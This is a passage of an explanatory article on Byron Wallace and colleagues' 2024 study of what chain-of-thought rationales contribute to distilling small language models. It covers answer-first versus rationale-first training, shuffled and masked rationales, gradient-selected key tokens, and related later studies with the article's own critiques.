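# Byron Wallace on What Chain-of-Thought Rationales Do in Distillation

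## What is chain-of-thought distillation, and what did Wallace and his co-authors test?

Chain-of-thought distillation trains a small language model on the written reasoning of a larger one. The larger model (the teacher) writes a short explanation for each question in a training set, and the smaller model (the student) learns to write that explanation along with the correct answer. In several papers from 2022 and 2023, students that learned from explanations mostly did better than students that learned from the answers alone, but it was less clear why.

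Byron Wallace is a computer scientist at Northeastern University, whose computing school, Khoury College, lists him as an expert on language models in biomedicine and on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Somin Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) investigated what chain-of-thought explanations contribute to distillation. They released a preprint in June 2024 and presented the work that November in Miami at EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing. They report that the explanation helps more when it comes after the answer, and that in this position a selection of its words, even in scrambled order, works about as well as the whole explanation.

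### One question, three ways to train on it

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, computing at each step a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on examples of one task. Each example pairs an input, such as a question, with a target, the text the model should write in response. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the target more probable.

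One training question in Wadhwa and colleagues' paper, about hiring a pitcher, asks who could probably throw a baseball faster, (A) a nerd or (B) a bodybuilder. The correct answer is B. The question comes with a rationale, also known as a chain of thought, which is a short text that connects a question to its answer. This one begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds" and goes on to link strength to a faster throw.

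There are three ways to turn this into a training target. In the table, *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *r* the rationale. The loss is the number that training is meant to lower, and it grows as the model gives less probability to the target.

| Training | What the student learns to write | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | B | $-\log P(y \mid x)$ |
| Rationale-first | The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds … B | $-\log P(r \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, r)$ |
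| Answer-first | B … The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds … | $-\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(r \mid x, y)$ |

In the real training text a special marker on each side of the final answer separates it from the rationale.

The two longer targets contain the same words in a different order. After rationale-first training, the student writes an explanation and then computes its answer from text that includes that explanation, which can help or mislead it. After answer-first training, the student writes the answer first, so the explanation can't change it. Whoever runs the student can then stop it right after the answer to avoid generating the explanation.

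In the loss for answer-first training, the first term is exactly the answer-only loss, and the rationale adds a second term. If the second term improves the student, the benefit must come through changes to the weights during training, because the student doesn't need to write a rationale at inference time.

### The results that made the question worth asking

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. Researchers found that very large models answered hard questions better when prompted to write out intermediate steps first. Small models didn't benefit. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) prompted OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), to write a rationale before answering. It scored 17.9% on a five-choice test of common sense, where random guessing would average 20%.

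So they trained OPT-1.3B to write a rationale before the answer. The teacher was a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. For each training question, they sampled 30 rationales from it, each ending in an answer, and discarded those with a wrong answer, which removed between a third and a half of them depending on the dataset. Compared with answer-only training, OPT-1.3B's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.0% on CommonsenseQA, from 60.2% to 67.0% on OpenBookQA and from 59.0% to 83.8% on QuaRel. Wadhwa and colleagues cite this as an average gain of 12.4%, but the average gain from these scores is about 11.9 points, most of it from QuaRel.

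The number of rationales mattered a lot. When Li and colleagues trained the student on a single rationale per question, it still beat answer-only training on two of the datasets, but on OpenBookQA it scored 50.0%, about ten points below answer-only training. They also compared ways of choosing which rationales to keep, such as picking a varied set or those to which the teacher assigned the highest probability. Random selection was hard to beat, and no subset matched the full 30.

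Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, separated the rationale from the answer altogether. Their teacher was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and their students were T5 models, the smallest with 220 million. They gave the student two tasks on the same questions. A prefix on the question told it whether to write the answer or the rationale, and training minimized a weighted sum of the two losses:

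$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

where λ sets how much the rationale counts. At test time they asked only for the answer. The student therefore never wrote out any reasoning when it was being scored, and it still gained on all four benchmarks. The largest gain was on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy went from 43.58% to 49.58%. The smallest was on CommonsenseQA, from 62.19% to 63.29%.

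Hsieh and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of training the model to write the rationale and then the answer in a single output. This did worse than the two-task method on every benchmark. It scored 43.50% on ANLI and 61.37% on CommonsenseQA, slightly below answer-only training. They took this as a reason to prefer the two-task method and didn't explore what it implied about how rationales work.

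The Northeastern group came to the subject through relation extraction, the task of finding the entities in a text and how they are related, such as that Bill Nelson works for NASA. In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) had GPT-3 write an explanation for each training example, then fine-tuned Flan-T5 Large (760 million parameters) on the relations plus the explanations. They measured success by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's reported relations that are right with the share of the true relations it finds.

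| Dataset | F1 without explanations | F1 with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04 (news) | 75.28 | 80.76 |
| ADE (drug side effects) | 83.15 | 92.17 |
| NYT (newspaper articles) | 91.03 | 95.23 |

The average gain is 6.23 points, which put the small model ahead of every earlier system in their comparison. Two details of the set-up come up again in the 2024 paper. GPT-3 received the correct relations before it wrote its explanation, and in the prompts the explanation came after the relations it explained. Wadhwa and colleagues also said that they did not try to evaluate the quality of the explanations.

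### The natural explanation and the three research questions

The natural explanation for this is that the student learns to reason. It trains on thousands of worked examples, learns the kind of steps the teacher takes, and takes similar steps on new questions. If so, the rationale should come before the answer, where its steps are useful. It should also make sense, because a jumbled argument has no steps to learn.

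Wadhwa and colleagues call this the naive suspicion and test it with three research questions. The first is whether it matters if the rationale comes before or after the answer. A related possibility is that the rationale's content is irrelevant and the student benefits only from the extra computation of writing more tokens. The second question is whether the rationale has to be coherent, or whether one could scramble its tokens and keep the improvement. The third is whether a few key tokens would work as well as the full text.

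Wallace and his co-authors used ablation, changing one property of the training text, retraining the student and measuring its accuracy. Earlier work had mostly tried to get better rationales out of the teacher. They instead took the rationales the teacher had written and moved, scrambled or cut them.

The field still uses the basic recipe, which Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) describe in two stages in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. First the teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each training question, and only the examples with a correct answer are kept. Then the student is fine-tuned on both the rationales and the answers. The students have changed, and now start with a good deal of reasoning ability from their earlier training. Kajitsuka and colleagues distilled into Qwen2.5 models of various sizes, tested them on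 five mathematics benchmarks, and found that in most cases the students scored lower than before distillation. On 15 tasks from a different benchmark, chosen because the teachers far outperformed the students, distillation helped in most configurations.

Kajitsuka and colleagues compare a trained student with the same student before any training on the task. In the 2024 paper, Wadhwa and colleagues compare students fine-tuned with and without rationales, so their results concern what rationales add to training on answers alone.

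### Models, datasets and prompts

The teacher in the 2024 experiments was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. That is small for a teacher; Li and colleagues had used one 25 times larger. Wallace and his co-authors note that GPT-4 or any other model able to write rationales could be used instead. The three students were GPT-2 XL (which the paper mostly calls GPT-2), Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Google's Gemma-2B, each with between one and three billion parameters.

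The datasets are the three that Li and colleagues had used, all multiple choice and all in English.

| Dataset | Choices | Training questions | Test questions | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 9,741 | 1,140 | 20% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 4,957 | 500 | 25% |
| QuaRel | 2 | 1,948 | 514 | 50% |

CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. For example, the answer to a question about what two conglomerates tentatively agreed to do is "do business". OpenBookQA combines elementary science facts with common sense. QuaRel, the source of the pitcher question, tests comparisons between physical quantities. In a typical item, a car is warmer after driving through sand than after driving around a parking lot, and the student has to choose whether the sand had more resistance or less.

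None of these questions needs a long derivation, and the average rationale was 36.3 tokens, about a sentence or two. The authors chose the datasets to stay consistent with earlier work. They left out relation extraction, despite their own results there, because its outputs are hard to score automatically. With multiple choice, the score is the percentage of test questions the student answers correctly, regardless of the quality of any rationale it writes.

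The authors fine-tuned every student the same way in each condition, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a 256-token output limit. They checked each model every 500 steps and stopped training after ten checks in a row showed no real improvement. They left most other settings at their defaults because they wanted to compare conditions rather than get the best possible score.

To get the rationales, they used one fixed prompt per dataset. It contained two sample questions, each with its answer choices, its correct answer and a rationale that the authors had written themselves. The training question followed, also with its correct answer, and the teacher had to supply a rationale "for why the selected choice answers the question". The resulting rationales are answer-conditioned. Mistral, for example, was given the answer that the bodybuilder throws faster and had to justify it. In the procedure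 that Kajitsuka and colleagues describe, by contrast, the teacher has to find the answer itself, and its failures drop out of the data. Supplying the answer also means that every training question can have a rationale, including those the teacher would have got wrong.

Each of the six sample rationales across the three prompts opens with the letter of its answer. The rationale for the CommonsenseQA sample about a president responding to an attack, for example, begins "The answer is A because". (One OpenBookQA sample, as printed, has the wrong choices attached. It asks about food in a cow's stomach, but its options include "mail box" and "front door", and "suitcase" is marked correct above a rationale about digestive enzymes.) Mistral's rationale for the pitcher question also opens this way, so in the rationale-first version of that example, the letter B appears both as the fourth word of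 the rationale and after it as the final answer.

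## Does it matter whether the rationale comes before or after the answer?

In Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments, every student model scored higher on every dataset when the rationale came after the answer. The reason is less clear, partly because many of the rationales placed before the answer may have included it in their opening words.

### How a rationale can improve an answer that comes before it

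By the chain rule of probability, the probability of writing both a rationale *r* and an answer *y* to a question *x* factors in two ways:

$$P(r, y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r) = P(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y)$$

These products are equal for any single probability distribution, but a student is trained on only one of them. Rationale-first training uses the first, and answer-first training uses the second, in which the factor for the answer doesn't contain *r*.

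The three students are decoder-only models, which compute each token's probability from the earlier tokens alone, so a rationale that comes after the answer can improve it only through the weights. It can do so by this route:

1. In training, the student assigns a probability to the correct answer given the question, then to each token of the rationale given the question, the answer and the rationale so far.
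2. To predict the rationale, it reuses the internal representations that it built while reading the question. Errors on the rationale therefore produce corrections to the weights that built those representations.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on both the answer and the rationale.
4. On a new question, the student computes P(y|x) with the adjusted weights.

For the pitcher question, a student trained to predict the words "more strength than nerds" may learn to represent strength when it reads "bodybuilder", and that may also help it choose B.

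Prompting alone doesn't change any weights, so a rationale can't help in this way. Wadhwa and colleagues cite the original work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which Jason Wei and colleagues found that large models did about as well with a chain of thought after the answer as with none. That suggested that the benefit comes from reasoning before answering, and Wadhwa and colleagues wanted to know whether the same holds in distillation.

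### The scores

The table gives the percentage of test questions that each student answered correctly. The last column is the answer-first score minus the rationale-first score.

| Student | Dataset | Answer-only | Rationale-first | Answer-first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | CommonsenseQA | 63.11 | 67.20 | 70.92 | 3.72 |
| GPT-2 XL | OpenBookQA | 60.20 | 69.71 | 70.26 | 0.55 |
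| GPT-2 XL | QuaRel | 59.05 | 66.27 | 71.04 | 4.77 |
| Phi-1.5 | CommonsenseQA | 67.77 | 70.83 | 72.56 | 1.73 |
| Phi-1.5 | OpenBookQA | 56.81 | 63.49 | 72.49 | 9.00 |
| Phi-1.5 | QuaRel | 76.82 | 79.99 | 81.36 | 1.37 |
| Gemma-2B | CommonsenseQA | 68.53 | 70.61 | 72.64 | 2.03 |
| Gemma-2B | OpenBookQA | 58.15 | 65.85 | 68.93 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2B | QuaRel | 73.39 | 74.90 | 78.16 | 3.26 |
| **Average** | | 64.87 | 69.87 | 73.15 | 3.28 |

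Rationale-first training gains about 5.0 points over answer-only training on average, and answer-first training gains about 8.3, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the order. The advantage of answer-first over rationale-first ranges from 0.55 to 9.00 points, and both extremes come from OpenBookQA.

Chance could explain some of these differences. A score near 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02), and the difference between two such scores, if independent, has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The standard error is probably smaller here because both students answer the same questions, but calculating it would require the question-by-question results. GPT-2's difference of 0.55 points on OpenBookQA amounts to fewer than three questions.

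The consistency across all nine comparisons is better evidence than any single row. If the order made no difference and the comparisons were independent, answer-first would win all nine about once in 512 tries. They aren't independent, because there are only three test sets, each used three times, and the same Mistral rationales train all three students. The authors also report no error bars or repeat runs with different random seeds, so we can't tell how much retraining the same student would change its score.

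Eight of the nine OpenBookQA scores can't have come from a single run on 500 questions, which would only produce multiples of 0.2%. They may be averages over several runs, or come from a different number of questions, but the authors don't explain. GPT-2's answer-only scores are also within about 0.1 points of the ones Li and colleagues reported for a different student, OPT-1.3B, and the authors don't comment on this. The match could affect the size of GPT-2's gains over answer-only training, but the comparison between the two orders doesn't use those scores.

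Overall, a modest advantage for answer-first training looks likely in this set-up. Its size is uncertain.

### How early the model settles on its answer

Wadhwa and colleagues also examined the internal layers of GPT-2 XL. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL) and makes its prediction from the output of the last one. The tuned lens, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, extracts a provisional prediction from each earlier layer. It trains a small linear map for each layer to convert that layer's output into a form that the model's final step can turn into token probabilities.

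The authors took test questions that the answer-only, rationale-first and answer-first versions of GPT-2 had all answered correctly, and checked at which layer the correct answer's probability passed 0.6. In 80% of cases, it passed by about layer 32 in the answer-first model, layer 39 in the rationale-first model and layer 44 in the answer-only model. In the one example they print in full, a question about what an electric car's motor runs on (the answer is "ions"), the layers were 27, 33 and 40.

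This fits the idea that a rationale after the answer changes how the student processes the question. But the analysis covered only questions that all three models got right, so the result can't explain why the answer-first model gets more questions right. Early confidence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

It is not entirely clear where the rationale-first reading comes from. The captions for the printed example refer to the "first occurrence of the correct label". If the rationale opens with "The answer is C", that occurrence comes before any of the explanation, so the reading would describe the student before it has reasoned.

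### Earlier and parallel results

Researchers had already found that explaining first can lower accuracy. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Their model scored 83.96% when it predicted the label and then explained it, while two versions that explained first scored 81.59% and 81.71%. These chose the label from the explanation alone. A network trained to do that scored 96.83% when it read human explanations, so most of the errors came from the explanations the models wrote.

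The same model with no explanations at all scored 84.01%, so explaining after the answer didn't improve accuracy either.

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, found a larger gap with T5-base on human explanations for CommonsenseQA questions. Predicting first scored 65.05% against 55.96% for explaining first when questions had three choices, and 57.74% against 46.93% when they had five. They attributed much of this gap to the explain-first predictor being trained on human explanations but tested on generated ones. When they trained it on generated explanations, its scores rose to 65.13% and 55.94%, which closed the gap for three choices and most of it for five.

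Their predict-first system used one model to predict and another to explain. The predictor never trained on explanations, so its scores are answer-only scores. They also trained a single model to produce both the label and the explanation. With all the explanations available, it scored 64.11% and 53.43%, slightly below the separate predictor on one version and about four points below it on the other. These two papers support the claim that a rationale can do harm when it comes before the answer, but they don't show the gain over answer-only training that Wadhwa and colleagues found when it comes after.

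Wadhwa and colleagues cite work from about the same time that does find that gain. In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024), Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large and T5-Large on rationales from GPT-3.5, on 12 tasks. Answer-first beat rationale-first in 18 of the 24 comparisons, tied in two and lost in four. The table shows the results for CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

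| Task | Student | Answer-only | Rationale-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 Large | 52.66 | 34.97 | 56.42 |
| CommonsenseQA | T5-Large | 69.53 | 49.63 | 70.59 |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Large | 6.14 | 6.97 | 6.59 |
| GSM8K | T5-Large | 5.45 | 6.07 | 5.91 |

On CommonsenseQA, Chen and colleagues' students scored 18 to 20 points lower with rationale-first training than with answer-only training, while students in the other paper scored 2 to 4 points higher. The effect of putting the rationale first clearly depends a lot on the details of the set-up. Chen and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign that complex problems need reasoning first. That is plausible, but the differences on GSM8K come to about five of the 1,319 test questions for GPT-2 and two for T5.

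Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the answer-first advantage. The first is that a rationale-first student bases its answer mostly on the rationale, so a small mistake or digression there can produce a wrong answer. They support this with a map of the model's attention, in which nearly all the tokens that weigh heavily on the answer are in the rationale rather than the question.

The other is that answer-first training gives hard examples more weight. When the student gets an answer wrong, they argue, it tries to justify that answer, so its rationale differs more from the teacher's and the loss on that example grows. In their plots, the gap between the loss on wrongly answered examples and the loss on correctly answered ones does widen under answer-first training, and hardly at all under rationale-first training. But the mechanism they describe doesn't quite fit the loss they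 write down, which is for P(r|x,y), where *y* is the correct answer. The student therefore never has to justify its own wrong answer during training. The questions it can't answer may simply also have rationales that it predicts badly.

### Tests from 2026

Newer results mostly favor training models to give the answer before the rationale when answers are short. A small video model in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also did better with the rationale after the answer.

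Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, tested two seven-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, on questions about images. On a task where the model decides whether an image supports a sentence, Qwen's score on contradictions before fine-tuning was 79.2 with the rationale first and 52.1 with the answer first. After fine-tuning, it was 87.4 with the rationale first and 88.4 with the answer first, and both models scored higher answer-first on all three labels. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match images to captions that use the same words in a different arrangement, the better order still varied after fine-tuning. LLaVA scored 12.5 points higher rationale-first on one subtask and 14.5 points higher answer-first on another.

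Wadhwa and colleagues trained a separate student for each order. Liang and colleagues instead trained each model on both orders together, then asked it for one or the other, so their results are about the order in which a trained model writes.

In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) first changed only the prompt. They told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it, and compared this with asking for the answer directly. Accuracy improved in 84.62% of 117 model-benchmark combinations. The improvement is surprising given Wei and colleagues' earlier result, and it can't come from changed weights. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model computes the answer differently when told to justify it afterward. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), asking for the answer before the reasoning also had an effect, changing 39 of a vision-language model's 500 predictions,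 correcting 29 errors and introducing eight.

Sin and colleagues' training experiment is more relevant to distillation. They fine-tuned ten open models on about 3,500 math problems with this loss, where *c* is the justification:

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(c_i \mid x, y, c_{<i})$$

This keeps the rationale's part of the answer-first loss and drops the answer's part. The models were not trained directly to produce correct answers, but they still beat direct answering in 91.11% of settings. Some of that gain comes from the prompt, but the trained models also beat untrained models given the prompt in 73.33% of settings. This is good evidence that training on a rationale that follows the answer can improve the answer by changing the model's weights. Each model was trained on its own justifications. When Sin and colleagues instead trained Mistral-Small on a stronger model's justifications, it scored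 36.40% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.17% using its own.

None of this shows that answering first beats reasoning first. Sin and colleagues used a direct answer as their baseline, and they expect explicit reasoning to keep its advantage on problems that need a long search. They also cite two 2025 studies that found answer-first fine-tuning did worse on vision tasks than training with no reasoning.

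### Did the rationale-first students reason before answering?

The biggest problem with the 2024 comparison is that the sample rationales in Mistral's prompts all begin with the answer. A student model that learns to write such rationales has to generate its answer before any explanation.

The factorisation shows what follows. Split the rationale *r* into the letter *a* that it names at the start and the explanation *s* that comes after:

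$$P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r) = P(a \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, a)\,P(y \mid x, a, s)$$

If *a* and *y* are always the same letter in the training data, the student can learn the last factor by copying *a*. That factor is then close to 1, which leaves P(a|x) P(s|x,a), the answer-first factorisation with *a* in place of *y*. So the "rationale-first" student answers, explains and then repeats its answer, and comparing it with an answer-first student can't show whether reasoning before answering helps.

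It also makes the 3.3-point average gap harder to explain, since the two students are doing nearly the same thing. Perhaps the rationale-first student sometimes miscopies its letter, or changes its answer after a poor explanation. Some of the gap could be chance. The authors don't report how often the letter in the rationale matched the final answer.

Not all the rationales had this opening. The example the authors use to illustrate the two orders begins "Friction is higher on rougher", with no letter. They don't say how common each kind was. If most rationales were like the friction one, the objection would be much weaker, though Mistral would still have written them knowing the answer.

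In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) test whether it matters if a model knows the answer when it writes a rationale. They had Qwen3-8B write two solutions to each of 935 math problems, one from a prompt containing only the problem and one from a prompt that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only solutions with correct final answers, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on each set with identical settings, and repeated this with three random seeds.

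On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model trained on solutions written without the answer averaged 95.1%, about the same as before training (95.2%). The model trained on answer-conditioned solutions averaged 78.9%, 16.2 points lower. The answer-conditioned solutions were shorter, but length wasn't the cause, because training on the other solutions cut to the same length still gave a score of 95.0%.

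Most of the harm came from solutions that state the answer early. Lee and colleagues split the answer-conditioned set by whether the answer appeared in the first 20% of the reasoning, and trained a model on each part. The model trained on the early-answer part scored 29.8 points below one trained on answer-blind solutions to the same problems. For the other part, the gap was 8.6 points. When they deleted the line where each early-answer solution first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, they recovered 83% of the 29.8-point gap.

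The wording of the prompt mattered too. When the model saw the answer but was told to derive it from scratch, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. Mistral's prompts asked it to justify a given answer, which is closer to the instruction that produced the larger loss.

So there's good reason to suspect that answer-conditioned rationales put rationale-first training at a disadvantage. It's only a suspicion because Lee and colleagues studied long derivations and found no significant loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and the 2024 datasets are all multiple choice. But they had trained their models on math, and they didn't test what happens when the training questions are multiple choice too. They also never put the answer first.

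One of their side experiments is relevant to the missing error bars. When they trained a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, on the larger model's solutions, the loss from answer-conditioning was 16.8 points with one seed, 4.0 with another and −0.2 with the third. The students in the 2024 paper are about that size, though their task was different and may well be more stable. Still, its average gap of 3.3 points would be easier to trust if the students had been trained with several seeds.

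The closest test of order with answer-conditioned rationales is in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026). A model trained to write such rationales before its prediction did worse, and its performance recovered when the same text came after the label. The proposed reason is that the writer of the training rationales already knew the outcome, while in use the model has to write a rationale without knowing the outcome and then rely on it to make the prediction.

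Li and colleagues' results also suggest that rationale-first training can do better with different rationales. Their teacher wasn't given the answers, and their rationale-first student scored higher on QuaRel than any student in the 2024 paper, including those trained answer-first. But their teacher was also much larger and supplied many rationales per question, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from withholding the answers.

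## Does the rationale have to make sense?

The rationale mostly doesn't have to make sense when the student answers before giving it, though its words do seem to need some connection to the question. When Wadhwa and colleagues used words related only to the answer, the gain disappeared.

### Meaningless tokens before the answer

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a student that writes a rationale before its answer might do better simply because it does more computation. Sachin Goyal and colleagues had already found that dummy tokens can improve a model's performance in this way.

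To see whether rationales work like this, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced them with identical placeholder tokens and trained GPT-2 to write these before its answer. This helped, in some cases substantially, up to about 11 tokens, after which the score leveled off and eventually fell. GPT-2 did no better with any number of placeholders than it had with real rationales.

So extra computation explains part of the rationale-first gain at most, and none of the answer-first gain.

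Filler might also help by making the target longer, which adds terms to the training loss. These terms could change the weights in a useful way whatever the text is. Testing this requires putting the filler after the answer, which the authors didn't do.

### Scrambled rationales

Next, the authors reordered the tokens in each rationale and retrained all three students with the reordered rationale placed before or after the answer. In the table, "change" is the difference from the same student trained on intact rationales in the same position.

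| Student | Dataset | Shuffled, before answer | Change | Shuffled, after answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | CommonsenseQA | 34.56 | −32.64 | 69.56 | −1.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | OpenBookQA | 41.64 | −28.07 | 70.15 | −0.11 |
| GPT-2 XL | QuaRel | 32.88 | −33.39 | 70.56 | −0.48 |
| Phi-1.5 | CommonsenseQA | 19.37 | −51.46 | 72.19 | −0.37 |
| Phi-1.5 | OpenBookQA | 38.81 | −24.68 | 69.51 | −2.98 |
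| Phi-1.5 | QuaRel | 45.28 | −34.71 | 81.01 | −0.35 |
| Gemma-2B | CommonsenseQA | 25.80 | −44.81 | 71.13 | −1.51 |
| Gemma-2B | OpenBookQA | 35.17 | −30.68 | 67.28 | −1.65 |
| Gemma-2B | QuaRel | 20.52 | −54.38 | 76.50 | −1.66 |
| **Average** | | 32.67 | −37.20 | 71.99 | −1.16 |

Answer-first students lose 1.2 points on average and keep about 86% of their gain over answer-only training. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the order of the tokens "does not matter" in this position, which is slightly too strong. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but all nine scores fell. The best evidence that answer-first training beats rationale-first training was also that all nine scores agreed, so if that counts as evidence there, it should count here too.

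A student predicting the next word of a scrambled sentence gets little help from grammar, but it can still learn which words are likely to appear, such as "strength" and "throw" for the pitcher question. That may be enough to improve how it represents the question.

The only shuffled rationale the authors print begins "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater a into translate could", and apart from its first three words it is the original sentence backwards. Reversing a sentence keeps every word next to its original neighbors, so it disrupts the sentence less than putting the words in random order. The authors say only that they shuffled the tokens within each rationale, so it isn't clear how typical this example is.

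Rationale-first students dropped from about 70% to 33%, close to the 32% that guessing would average across the three datasets. They weren't just guessing, though, because all three students scored below the 50% expected from guessing on QuaRel, with Gemma at only 20.52%. This is probably because they often gave no valid answer. A student that has learned to write scrambled text may have trouble ending it. This kind of failure did occur in the next experiment, where rationale-first students often kept writing until they reached the output limit.

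The collapse is therefore weak evidence that these students need coherent reasoning. Shuffling also moves the answer letter, which probably came in the first few words of many intact rationales.

### Hidden tokens

The authors also replaced between 10% and 90% of each rationale's tokens, chosen at random, with mask tokens and left the rest in order. They report the results in a chart.

Hiding up to about 20% of the rationale's tokens made little difference, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. From 40% on, rationale-first students got worse quickly, and at 60% they did worse than students trained only on answers. Answer-first students did better than answer-only students until more than about 60% of the tokens were hidden, and then fell to the same level.

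A rationale with 90% of its tokens hidden doesn't help, even though it is as long as the original and comes in the same place. This is evidence against the idea that any text after the answer will help.

### Choosing the tokens that matter

If some tokens can go, perhaps a few of them do most of the work. To find these, Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each part of a model's input contributes to its output. They applied it to a GPT-2 that had learned to write the rationale first:

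1. Start from a neutral input *x′*, such as all zeros, in place of the real input *x*.
2. Move from *x′* to *x* in *p* equal steps.
3. At each step, measure how sensitive the model's output *f* (here, for the final answer) is to a small change in token *i*.
4. Average these sensitivities and multiply by the total change in token *i*.

As a formula:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{\partial f\!\left(x' + \frac{k}{p}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

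(The authors print *k/m* inside the parentheses, where *m* is elsewhere the length of the question. This looks like a slip for *k/p*.)

They kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens of each rationale, put them after the answer, and retrained all three students. For the pitcher question, they print the selection as "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster".

They compared this with two other ways of choosing words. In the first, they paid crowdworkers $15 an hour to read about 2,000 QuaRel rationales and mark up to 15 words in each that were needed to answer the question. In the second, they ignored the rationale and took the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer according to Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of news text.

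The table averages the scores of the three students.

| Text after the answer | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.47 | 58.39 | 69.75 | 64.87 |
| Full rationale | 72.04 | 70.56 | 76.85 | 73.15 |
| Top 15 tokens | 73.32 | 71.51 | 77.66 | 74.16 |
| Top 15 tokens, shuffled | 72.78 | 71.19 | 77.42 | 73.80 |
| Crowdworkers' words | – | – | 73.42 | – |
| Words similar to the answer | 66.95 | 58.37 | 69.17 | 64.83 |

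The top 15 tokens work as well as the full rationale, and slightly better in seven of the nine comparisons. Shuffling them lowers the score by about 0.4 points. The tokens in the paper's shuffled example are thoroughly mixed up, so this is better evidence than the reversed sentence that order hardly matters.

The crowdworkers' words give about half of the full rationale's gain on QuaRel. Of the words they chose, 73% were also in the gradient selection (the precision), and they found 59% of the tokens in that selection (the recall). So they picked fewer words, roughly four for every five selected tokens, as expected when the authors had asked for a minimal set. People may be worse at spotting the useful words, or they may have kept too few. The authors warn that a different annotation task could give a different result.

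Words similar to the answer don't help the student. They depend only on the answer, so the student can't get better at predicting them by paying closer attention to the question.

### How few tokens, and does the choice matter?

Wadhwa and colleagues say in their abstract that "a small number of key tokens" is enough. Fifteen is a small number, but it's 41% of the average rationale, which has only 36.3 tokens. They don't report results for five or ten tokens.

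The selection for the pitcher question also includes the answer letter. A model that writes the rationale first can easily get its final answer by copying that letter, so a method that selects tokens by their influence on the answer will naturally pick it. This probably doesn't inflate the scores, because a student that writes the answer first has already written the letter and learns little by repeating it. But the ranking partly reflects which token names the answer, not only which words link the answer to the question.

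A bigger gap is the lack of a student trained on 15 randomly chosen tokens. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether these tokens are special or whether any 41% of a rationale would do. The closest comparison is the masking experiment, where hiding 60% of a rationale leaves about 15 tokens. With that much hidden, the gain had nearly disappeared for answer-first students, while students trained on the chosen tokens kept all of it. This suggests that the choice of tokens matters, but the comparison is imperfect because a student trained on masked rationales also has to learn to write the masks.

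Later work includes the random control, though only for rationale-first training. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, shortened solutions to math problems and exam questions one token at a time. At each step they tried deleting every remaining token and removed the one whose loss did least damage to

$$\log P(R_K, A \mid Q)$$

where *Q* is the question, *A* the answer and *R_K* the reasoning that remains. They then trained seven-billion-parameter students on the shortened solutions. At equal lengths, these students beat students trained on solutions with randomly deleted tokens, and the random version did especially badly when little text was left. On grade-school math, the method mostly kept numbers and symbols, and pronouns were among the first things to go.

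That's good evidence that some tokens matter more than others when the student has to reason before it answers. It doesn't settle whether the same is true for text that comes after the answer.

### Rationales borrowed from other questions

A shuffled rationale still has the words written for its question, so a harsher test is to give the student words from a different question's rationale.

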